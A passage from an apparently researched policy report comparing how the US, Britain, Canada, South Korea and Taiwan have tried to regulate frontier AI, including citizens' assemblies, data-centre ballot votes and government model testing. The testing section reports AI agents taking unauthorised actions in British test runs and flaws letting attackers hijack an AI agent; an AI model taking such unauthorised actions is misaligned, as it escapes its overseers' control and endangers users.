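The measures that bound developers all relied on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes and that fit frontier AI poorly. Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand information, but his reporting rules could not stop a dangerous release. Trump's officials used export law to restrict foreigners' access, but a company that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans, whatever the risk to them. Neither statute requires developers to test their models or reduce the models' risks. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would give officials a clearer legal basis.

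These cases partly support Scheuerman's fear that power will shift to the executive. Officials took a major product offline by letter and wrote a review process that the public could not read. Courts and congressional committees could question these decisions, but mostly after officials had made them. Executive orders are also a poor basis for long-term planning. Biden's rules lasted less than 15 months before his successor abolished them, whereas a future governor of California could not repeal SB 53 alone.

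### Do promises prepare for law?

The case that voluntary agreements help legislation is strongest at state level. Supporters of both Californian bills could point to what companies had already promised or were doing. A promise gives legislators a tested text to copy and makes it harder for a company to call the same duty impossible. Biden's order had a similar effect, as its 10²⁶ threshold remained in the laws of California, New York and Illinois after Trump revoked the order. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act includes many of the accord's principles, though its sponsors introduced it two months before the accord.

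In Congress, a voluntary promise can also remove the reason to vote for a law. In the earlier example of Tsebelis's arithmetic, the present law stood at 2 on a scale of strictness and the most cautious of the three veto players wanted 3, so all three could accept a law at up to 4. If companies voluntarily raise their practice to 3, the cautious player has what he wants and will reject anything stricter. The improvement is less secure than a law at 3, because the companies can return to 2 at any time. If they do, the cautious player will have a reason to legislate again once he finds out.

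The federal record is consistent with this account but does not prove it. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and more than three years later Congress has not passed any frontier law. It might well have failed to pass one even without them. In September 2026, Trump signed the accord 13 days after 107 House Democrats had asked for votes on AI safeguards. The text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" as the technology evolves (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). The accord did not end state legislation, and California enacted new laws on validating AI auditors soon afterwards.

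The president's intentions seem to matter more than the wording of a voluntary agreement. Biden treated the companies' promises as a first step and made some of them compulsory within months. Trump presented the accord as a reason to trust companies to police themselves. His satisfaction with their promises is an obstacle to a law as long as he can veto bills.

The accord may still create an unintended need for legislation. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, but competitors who coordinate can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could remove that risk by setting the standards itself or by granting an exemption. Its new members take office three days after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors, and Democratic committee chairs will be able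 to demand the auditors' findings.

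## Britain, Canada and South Korea

A British government with a large majority can pass almost any law it wants. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, and the government controls most of the House's timetable. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, but by convention it does not vote down bills promised in the winning party's manifesto. Canada's Liberals governed without a majority from 2021 and needed votes from at least one other party to pass bills. In South Korea in 2024, the president's opponents controlled the single-chamber National Assembly, but he could veto its bills.

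If fewer veto players meant faster law, Britain would have regulated frontier AI first and South Korea last. The dates show almost the reverse:

| Step | Britain | Canada | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | No government bill | 16 June 2022 | 31 May 2024 |
| Enactment | None | None, the bill lapsed on 6 January 2025 (935 days) | 21 January 2025 (235 days) |
| First duty in force | None | None | 22 January 2026 (601 days) |
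| First enforcement | None | None | No fines before January 2027 |

### The bill Britain never introduced

In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models. On 17 July, the King read out the new government's legislative programme and said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The government announced no AI bill.

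According to Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for AI legislation, the government was supposed to have a draft bill ready at the end of 2024 and later promised a consultation, but by the spring of 2026 it had published neither (Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*). In November 2025 peers asked for dates, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied to a similar question that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

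A new parliamentary session opened in May 2026, again without a frontier bill. That month Narayan told the Commons that the government was building its own expertise, encouraging a market in checks on AI systems, and regulating AI "at the point of use" (Westminster Brief). Under this approach, for example, the financial regulator oversees a bank's use of AI. Narayan had said in February that this was right for the "vast majority" of AI systems. The manifesto promise concerned the small remainder, which the approach did not address. In July, when peers asked about AI legislation, a minister mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By September Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no progress under him either.

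### Why ministers held back

Relations with Washington are the explanation that best fits the timing of the delay. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, *The Guardian* reported that ministers had postponed the bill partly to stay in line with his administration. Its sources were unnamed, but Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration that month.

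Britain also risked losing its early access to American models. Its AI Security Institute can test them before release only because the developers allow it. Narayan told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. Washington can also interrupt this access. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that it had blocked outside testers from new models for a time before British testing resumed.

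A second worry is that companies might keep their products out of a strictly regulated country. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier law, so its 7% must have other causes. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the effect stricter AI rules might have, though European privacy or competition law could also explain it.

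Ministers usually talk about growth. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, the then technology secretary called AI "a key driver of economic strength and hard power". But Labour's manifesto had promised both growth and binding rules, so a wish for growth can't explain on its own why the party pursued growth and not the rules. A law confined to a handful of mostly American developers would also have imposed few direct costs on British firms.

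The copyright dispute explains some of the delay after mid-2025. Developers want to train models on books, music and films without asking permission, and the Lords repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons to try to protect artists. In June 2025, *The Guardian* reported that ministers now planned one large bill covering both AI safety and copyright. The safety rules would therefore have to wait for a settlement on copyright, a delay ministers could have avoided by keeping the two subjects apart. Ministers gave Parliament a progress report that December (UK Parliament, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update*, 2025) and a full report with proposed next steps on 18 March 2026 (Kendall, 2026), but the law firm Osborne Clarke judged in its *Regulatory Outlook* that the government's next response did not significantly advance the matter.

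Lack of parliamentary time is the least convincing explanation. The first session lasted nearly two years. During it, the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 (UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*) and later proposed 64 amendments to it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The government could have found time for a short bill covering a few developers.

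Ministers may also never have agreed on the bill's purpose. Evidence to a parliamentary inquiry (UK Parliament) quotes the government describing the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". In October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree how far any rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

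### What Parliament asked for in 2026

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator after an inquiry lasting more than a year. It had closed its call for written evidence on 5 September 2025 and was still hearing witnesses the following February (UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*). Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), an account of one hearing, notes that at least 13 British regulators deal with AI in some way but none has it as its main job.

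This went much further than Labour's promise. A bill to protect human rights wherever organisations use AI would affect thousands of businesses and public bodies. The EU and Colorado had to postpone high-risk rules with a similarly broad reach. The single regulator also has opponents, including the Conservative peer Lord Harper, who said in a Lords debate in June that existing regulators should apply common principles and weigh them against growth (Parallel Parliament (2026)). The committee's case for a broad bill is reasonable, since most people meet AI through an employer or a public service rather than a frontier developer. But a separate, shorter bill would be a better way to get quick rules for frontier models.

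The Labour MP Alex Sobel wanted more drastic measures. In May he proposed an amendment to the cyber bill, supported by 11 MPs, that would have let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The government rejected the idea. In September he introduced a bill to ban "artificial superintelligence", which it defines as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can displace or evade the human authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government help, and the government refused to back this one (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

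### A clause in the cyber bill

The OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins changed what ministers said. A spokesperson conceded in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026)). On 12 October Narayan, by then in the cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier factory laws had gone unenforced. But those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, and Britain's AI testers, though expert, have no such right. The government later announced another £120 million for the testers, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money will pay for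 more testing but won't oblige any company to submit a model.

The October plans contained few legal measures. The government said it would explore strengthening the cyber bill and find ways to learn from near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers (Woollacott, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, 2026).

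A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed an AI clause for the cyber bill. It said the clause would help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that detailed regulations and a consultation would follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests and impose sanctions. If a power company relied on a frontier model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and fall under the bill. Miller, in *Cyber security*, complains that the clause is too narrow, because it only lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked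 for an example of such an incident, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's reading is probably the safer guide to what ministers intend, because Miller wrote after the main debates and Smith before them. Much will depend on the regulations, which have not yet been published.

The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). If they agree that day, the bill will have taken at least 390 days but the AI clause only about seven weeks. Like the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images, the clause could move quickly because a suitable bill was already under way.

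The clause would leave most of the work undone. On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law on AI safety. For example, officials have no legal right of access to models, developers don't have to report incidents, and nobody has the power to halt a deployment. The committee also warned that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. That makes enforcement harder but not impossible, since the EU regulates the same companies through their sales in Europe.

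### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government did introduce a bill. On 16 June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, presented Bill C-27. Its first two parts rewrote the privacy rules for businesses, and the third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

The act would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems. A company responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if it was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for breaking the ordinary duties could have reached C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, and fines for the worst offences could have reached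 C$25 million or 5%. None of the American state laws on frontier AI sets fines nearly that high.

But the bill did not define a high-impact system. The cabinet would have done that later by regulation, so members of parliament were voting on heavy penalties without knowing who might face them. In a companion document of March 2023, the government estimated that the first regulations would take at least two years after the bill passed. It defended the delegation on the usual ground that regulations are easier to update than a statute. Critics worried about giving this power to Champagne's department, which promoted the AI industry and would also have written the rules and employed the commissioner who enforced them.

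Critics also pointed out that the bill covered only harm to individuals, which left out damage to communities or elections. They noted that it exempted federal government departments and that the government had not consulted the public on it beforehand.

Champagne answered many of these objections in the autumn of 2023 by proposing seven classes of high-impact use, separate duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and clearer powers for the commissioner. His amendments improved the act, but they were so extensive that the Commons industry committee effectively had a new act to study. The committee had only begun its hearings that September, 15 months after the bill was introduced. It started voting on the text in the spring of 2024, beginning with the privacy parts, and never reached the part on AI.

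In autumn 2024 a Conservative protest over documents about a green-technology fund blocked nearly all business in the full House. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session, and unfinished government bills normally lapse with it.

The lack of a majority made this worse, because the Liberals could not force the bill through committee or end the protest on their own. It was not the only cause, since the House had approved the bill in principle in April 2023, and a clearer bill covering only AI could have advanced from there while the committee argued about privacy.

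Canada was left with a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, which Champagne had launched in September 2023 as a stopgap. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in May 2025, soon said that the government would not bring the act back in its old form and would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. By the end of 2025 the government had not introduced a successor to the act.

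### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korean legislators had been proposing general AI laws since July 2020, but their bills expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Ahn Cheol-soo, a former software entrepreneur, introduced a new bill on 31 May, the day after the next term began. Others followed from both main parties. The Assembly's science committee merged 19 of them into the AI Basic Act and approved it on 26 November.

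A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The Assembly voted it down within hours and impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The next day it impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, promulgated the act on 21 January 2025.

The crisis probably did little to speed up the act, because the parties had settled the text before it began. The presidential veto also remained, and Han used it on six other bills a week before the AI vote. The act survived because both parties wanted it. It puts duties on companies, but it also commits the state to support AI research, data centres and start-ups, and this help for industry had few opponents. Canada's government had instead attached its AI rules to a contested privacy law.

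The act left the compute threshold for its safety duties to a presidential decree, which set it at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in California. A model must also meet criteria for how advanced it is and how widely it could affect people's safety and rights. Developers of covered models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties also apply to foreign companies that serve the Korean market, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in the country. Officials reportedly said in January 2026 that no existing model met all the criteria. Outside researchers had estimated that a few models released in 2025 used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the other criteria may exclude more models than the threshold does.

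The Korean act, like the Canadian bill, left a central definition to the executive. But it set a starting date, 22 January 2026, so officials had a year to finish the decree. The Canadian cabinet would have chosen when the AI part of C-27 took effect and could have waited indefinitely.

The Korean act is binding, but its penalties are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, that is 0.004% of revenue, a fiftieth of California's maximum. Before fining a developer for neglecting its safety duties, the ministry has to investigate and order it to stop or correct the violation, and it can impose the fine only if the developer ignores the order. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in January 2027. Large companies may obey anyway because defying a ministry in an important market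 is bad for business, but they would have the same reason to follow a voluntary agreement.

### Ability, will and strength

| | Ability to act | Will to act | Strength of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | High, with a large majority | Low from early 2025, rising since the break-ins | No frontier law |
| Canada | Moderate, without a majority | High until 2024, then low | Strong on paper, but never enacted |
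| South Korea | Moderate, with a divided government | High in both main parties | Binding, with a very small fine |

The simple prediction fails in these three countries, but Tsebelis's theory does not, because its predictions also depend on what the veto players want. From early 2025, British ministers seem to have preferred the present law to the alternatives. In South Korea several players could have stopped the act, but all of them preferred a modest law to none. Their agreement also helps explain why the law is so mild, since a fine large enough to worry developers might have lost the support of those who mainly wanted to promote the industry.

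Three countries are too few to separate the effect of the number of veto players from the effects of their other differences. For example, Britain's testers rely on American companies much more than South Korea's act does. The time each country took also depends on the starting date used. South Korea took about four and a half years, counting from the first bill in 2020.

Britain's concentrated power still helps it somewhat to act quickly. Once ministers wanted an AI clause, they took 36 days to go from publishing it to debating it in the Commons, and they needed no other party's votes. A later government with a similar majority could remove the clause just as easily, whereas in South Korea a president and an Assembly controlled by different parties would have to agree on repeal.

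## Citizens' assemblies and ballot measures

British ministers promised a frontier AI bill in 2024 but were not obliged to introduce one. Citizens can take a more direct part in such decisions through citizens' assemblies and ballot measures. In a citizens' assembly, dozens or hundreds of residents, chosen mostly by lot, hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. A ballot measure puts a question to every voter in a town or state, and a majority can often make law without the legislature.

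Citizens' assemblies have discussed how AI systems should behave, but their recommendations were not binding. American voters have made binding rules through ballot measures, but only about data centres, the buildings where companies train and run their AI models.

### Taiwan's online assembly

By late 2023, criminal groups in Taiwan were advertising bogus investments on social media under the names of famous people, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang. AI made such fakes cheaper and more convincing. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to hold an online assembly with Stanford University. The assembly used deliberative polling, in which people answer the same questionnaire before and after a discussion so the organisers can see how opinions change.

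According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers texted 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate below 1%. From these they chose people to match the population by gender, age and region, and recruited some digital professionals separately. On the afternoon of 23 March 2024, 447 people met in 44 online groups of about ten. Software divided the speaking time and prompted quiet members to talk. The participants watched two short videos, discussed policy options and put questions to a panel of experts. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 people stayed to the end and completed both questionnaires.

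Tang later called the participants "statistically the same as the wider polity", which overstates the match. About 88% had a university education, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's employees.

The assembly's official subject was "information integrity", meaning that people can find accurate and reliable information online. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* lists four topics: whether platforms should regulate themselves or government should supervise them more, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, help users maintain it and raise its standards. Participants rated proposals from 0 to 10, and the ministry counted 6 or more as support:

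| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Government should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Government should impose heavy fines on platforms whose use of AI harms information integrity | 85.5% | −4.4 |
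| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

These majorities are large, but most were slightly larger before the discussion. They also leave the first topic unsettled, because at least 71% of participants must have agreed both that platforms should bear the main responsibility and that government should. The 27-point fall in support for disclosing algorithms is more informative, because it suggests that an afternoon's discussion can change people's minds on a question they haven't thought much about.

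Tang has since described the assembly as a response to fraudulent advertising. None of the proposals in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' published results dealt specifically with scam advertisements, although the ministry's *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly* includes a recommendation that platforms verify information to stop false and fraudulent content from spreading.

### The anti-fraud law

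Taiwan's legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act 111 days after the assembly. The draft act required large platforms to verify and disclose who pays for an advertisement (ECCT, *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures*, 2024). It also required foreign platforms to appoint a legal representative in Taiwan and let officials slow or block a platform after severe breaches (Chin, *Cabinet approves bills targeting scams*). A platform that fails to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of a government notice can face a fine of up to NT$25 million, about $780,000 (Shan, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*, 2024).

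| Step | Date | Days since Cabinet approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet approves the bill | 9 May 2024 | 0 |
| Legislature passes it | 12 July 2024 | 64 |
| Act takes effect | 31 July 2024 | 83 |
| Ministry names four foreign platform operators that must comply | September 2024 | About four months |
| First fine on a platform | 22 May 2025 | 378 |

The dates of passage and entry into force come from Chung (2024), in *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*, and Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*. Tang said the ministry turned the citizens' ideas into law. But the government had started regulating investment ads well before the assembly met. In May 2023 the legislature amended five laws, partly to make platforms check the real names of people who advertise investments, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *黃仁勳教你存股*. By that October, platforms had to remove suspected investment scams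 within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000, Taipei Times (2023) reported.

Two weeks before the assembly, Tang told legislators that the government would seek legal power over large advertising platforms, according to Taipei Times (2024). Taipei Times (2024) reported on 22 March, the day before the assembly, that the Interior Ministry was already drafting a special anti-fraud law and planned to submit it in late April.

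The assembly therefore did not start the bill, nor did it visibly speed it up, since the Cabinet approved the text slightly later than planned. It may have affected the details. The draft required advertisers to disclose AI-generated images of people, which fits the strong support for labels, but the match alone doesn't show that the clause came from the assembly. The ministry says only that the results "correspond" to the draft.

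Tang did use the assembly's results in an April meeting with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, where she asked the companies to respond to the citizens' wishes on labelling AI content, citing sources and suspending persistent deceivers. According to the transcript, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Meta and Google mainly described work they already had under way. Google, for example, had launched a tool for labelling realistic AI videos on YouTube the month before.

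The legislature probably moved quickly because fraud was so common. Telecom and online fraud made up 18% to 31% of new cases at district prosecutors' offices, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. Opposition parties held a majority of the seats, but some of their voters were losing money too.

The act is binding on advertising platforms but not on frontier developers as such. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million in May 2025 and NT$15 million in June, about $533,000 in total. Tang says scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within 12 months of the act taking effect. The figure comes from the minister who promoted the law, and it covers only one kind of scam.

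### Who sets the questions

AI companies have held their own public consultations. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for its "constitution", a written set of rules used in training its Claude models. Ovadya and colleagues describe the participants as a roughly representative sample of the American public. Anthropic removed duplicate principles, reworded some slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the clauses in training a model that it released. Anthropic decided how much the project affected that model.

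Meta has worked with Stanford since 2022 on what it calls community forums. At Tang's April meeting, Meta's representative described a recent forum on AI with participants from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. They too wanted labels and sources. The forum did not oblige Meta to do anything, but the representative presented their view as support for the labelling Meta was developing with other companies.

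Claudia Chwalisz, who heads DemocracyNext, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, calls such experiments useful building blocks. But she objects that the companies choose the questions, often leave out the important ones and need not follow the answers. In DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she asks whether companies can create genuine oversight of themselves this way or are mainly seeking legitimacy.

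The agenda matters even if every participant speaks freely. A company can ask participants how politely a chatbot should refuse a request without asking them whether to release it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that companies may keep contentious matters off the agenda, deliberately or not, and that a consensus can hide who was absent from the discussion. They want people outside the companies to be able to organise, obtain independent information and challenge the companies' decisions.

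Some of this criticism also applies to Taiwan. The ministry commissioned the assembly and described the participants' views as "important references" for policy. That puts the assembly at L1 on Ovadya and colleagues' ladder, where a panel only informs the authority. The Taiwanese case looked stronger because the ministry was part of a government that was preparing a bill.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can lock an organisation into a poor decision if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. An afternoon session with 447 unusually well-educated people would therefore be a weak basis for a rule that nobody could veto.

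### The votes on data centres

Voters had a much more direct say in the American elections of 3 November 2026. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states and found that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives rather than elected officials, and that 77% of voters opposed data centre development. It also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

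Other counts differ, probably because trackers include different measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45 measures, 20 of them in Ohio. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that voters approved 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio and the rest in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey and Wisconsin. Voters rejected one measure, which would have required public hearings on large industrial projects in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

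The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) exaggerates what they decided. The votes were local, and its own article says that at least six places specifically voted for bans. The measures included:

- Bans on new data centres, which 76% of voters supported in Urbana, Ohio, and 77% in Hubbard, Ohio.
- Caps on electricity use, the most common approach, typically at 25 megawatts.
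- Temporary halts, in some cases for 180 days.
- Requirements that officials obtain public approval before allowing a project.
- A ten-year ban in Kansas on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse.

Such a limit can bind a company without its consent. National Law Review notes that a measure adopted by ballot can also be harder to undo than an ordinary local rule. But many states protect "vested rights", which let a developer finish a project under the rules that applied when the project won approval. The measures therefore mostly affect future projects.

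Local bans on data centres have so far had little effect on the national supply of computing. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. National Law Review adds that the limits could raise the value of existing centres, which may benefit the companies that own them.

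### Why the votes did not reach model training

A data centre needs land, water, power and usually a local permit. American states leave most land-use decisions to local government, and in many places residents can put these decisions to a vote. Neighbours experience many of the harms, including noise and higher electricity bills, and can judge them without access to company secrets.

A town has less control over AI training than Cambridge had over its gene-splicing laboratories, because a company that can't build in Urbana can train its model elsewhere and still offer it to Urbana's residents. A limit on megawatts also doesn't distinguish between a data center that trains a dangerous model and one that streams films. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt cap. Local voters in California also face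 a legal obstacle, because SB 53 overrides recent city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk.

A statewide vote could go further. California's citizens can propose a statute and vote on it at the November election in an even-numbered year, and the state has already shown that it can bind frontier developers. An initiative that required yearly audits, for example, could bypass a reluctant legislature and the governor's veto. But the legislature can't amend such a statute without another public vote, unless the measure allows it. A compute threshold adopted by initiative could therefore stay in force long after it stopped identifying the most dangerous models. The United States has no national referendum, and Congress could still preempt a law passed by a state's voters.

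### Which questions to put to citizens

Ballot measures work best for a yes-or-no question about something voters can see, such as whether to allow a large data centre or grant it a tax break. A statewide vote could also settle a simple principle, such as whether outsiders should check developers' safety claims. It is a poor way to set detailed rules, since voters can't amend the proposed text and may have to wait two years to correct it.

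An assembly is better at weighing one good against another. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a limit on catastrophic risk. Experts can estimate a model's risks and benefits, but they have no special authority to decide what chance of a mass-casualty accident is worth taking for faster medical research. A few hundred residents could spend several weekends on that question. Their answer would also last longer than a technical threshold because it would not depend on how developers train their models.

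Residents would be much less useful for judging whether a particular model met the limit, and auditors or a regulator would do this better. Much of the evidence is confidential, and some of it could help an attacker. An assembly could hear this evidence in private, but other citizens could not then check its reasoning.

Convening a citizens' assembly need not take long. In Taiwan, advisers met to discuss the briefing materials on 6 February 2024, and the assembly took place 46 days later. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 30% in that time. A more thorough process would take longer, though a standing body can save some of the preparation. Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has a permanent council of residents chosen by lot. The council also picks the topics for citizens' assemblies, so a sponsor does not set the agenda. Neither an assembly nor a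 ballot could decide within a day whether to stop a dangerous release, so officials must hold that power.

An assembly's answer on acceptable risk would still need legal force. A legislature could require the regulator to adopt the assembly's limit or publicly give reasons for changing it. This would be L2 on Ovadya and colleagues' ladder. Elected politicians could still change the arrangement, but developers would have to comply because the regulator could enforce the limit against them.

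## Organisations between the public and the legislature

Few people will ever sit in a citizens' assembly or vote on an AI rule. Between elections they depend mostly on mediating organisations, which do four main jobs. Testing institutes and inquiries find facts. Expert groups and campaigners draft compromises that a majority can accept, as the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice did in nine months. Unions and trade associations represent interests by telling legislators what their members will support. Auditors check whether companies follow the law or keep their own promises. None of them can bind a frontier developer, so someone with legal power must still act on their work.

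### Government testers

Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States created a similar body within the Commerce Department, known since 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, often before the company releases the model to the public. But neither body can require a company to hand over a model.

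CAISI gets access to AI models through voluntary agreements with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says that the agreements cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models.

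These tests have improved products. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Companies have good reason to accept this kind of help, since they want to find such flaws before their customers do.

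Laws that changed because of an institute's findings are much harder to find. AISI came close to prompting such a change in the summer of 2026. In 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, and in October the government proposed an AI clause for its cyber bill. But by then the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins had made the same danger obvious, so the government might well have proposed the clause without AISI's tests.

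The June 2026 export order against Anthropic is a better, though unclear, example of a binding decision based on government testing. An American official attributed the order to the government's own evaluation. CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, but the public record does not show whether its testers took part.

Britain's model testers at AISI have not worked closely with legislators. On 7 September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued in July that AISI was "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Westminster Brief reports that Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, told the Commons that AISI's tests had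 not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her complaint is a little unfair to AISI, which could not have blocked Grok whatever its tests found.

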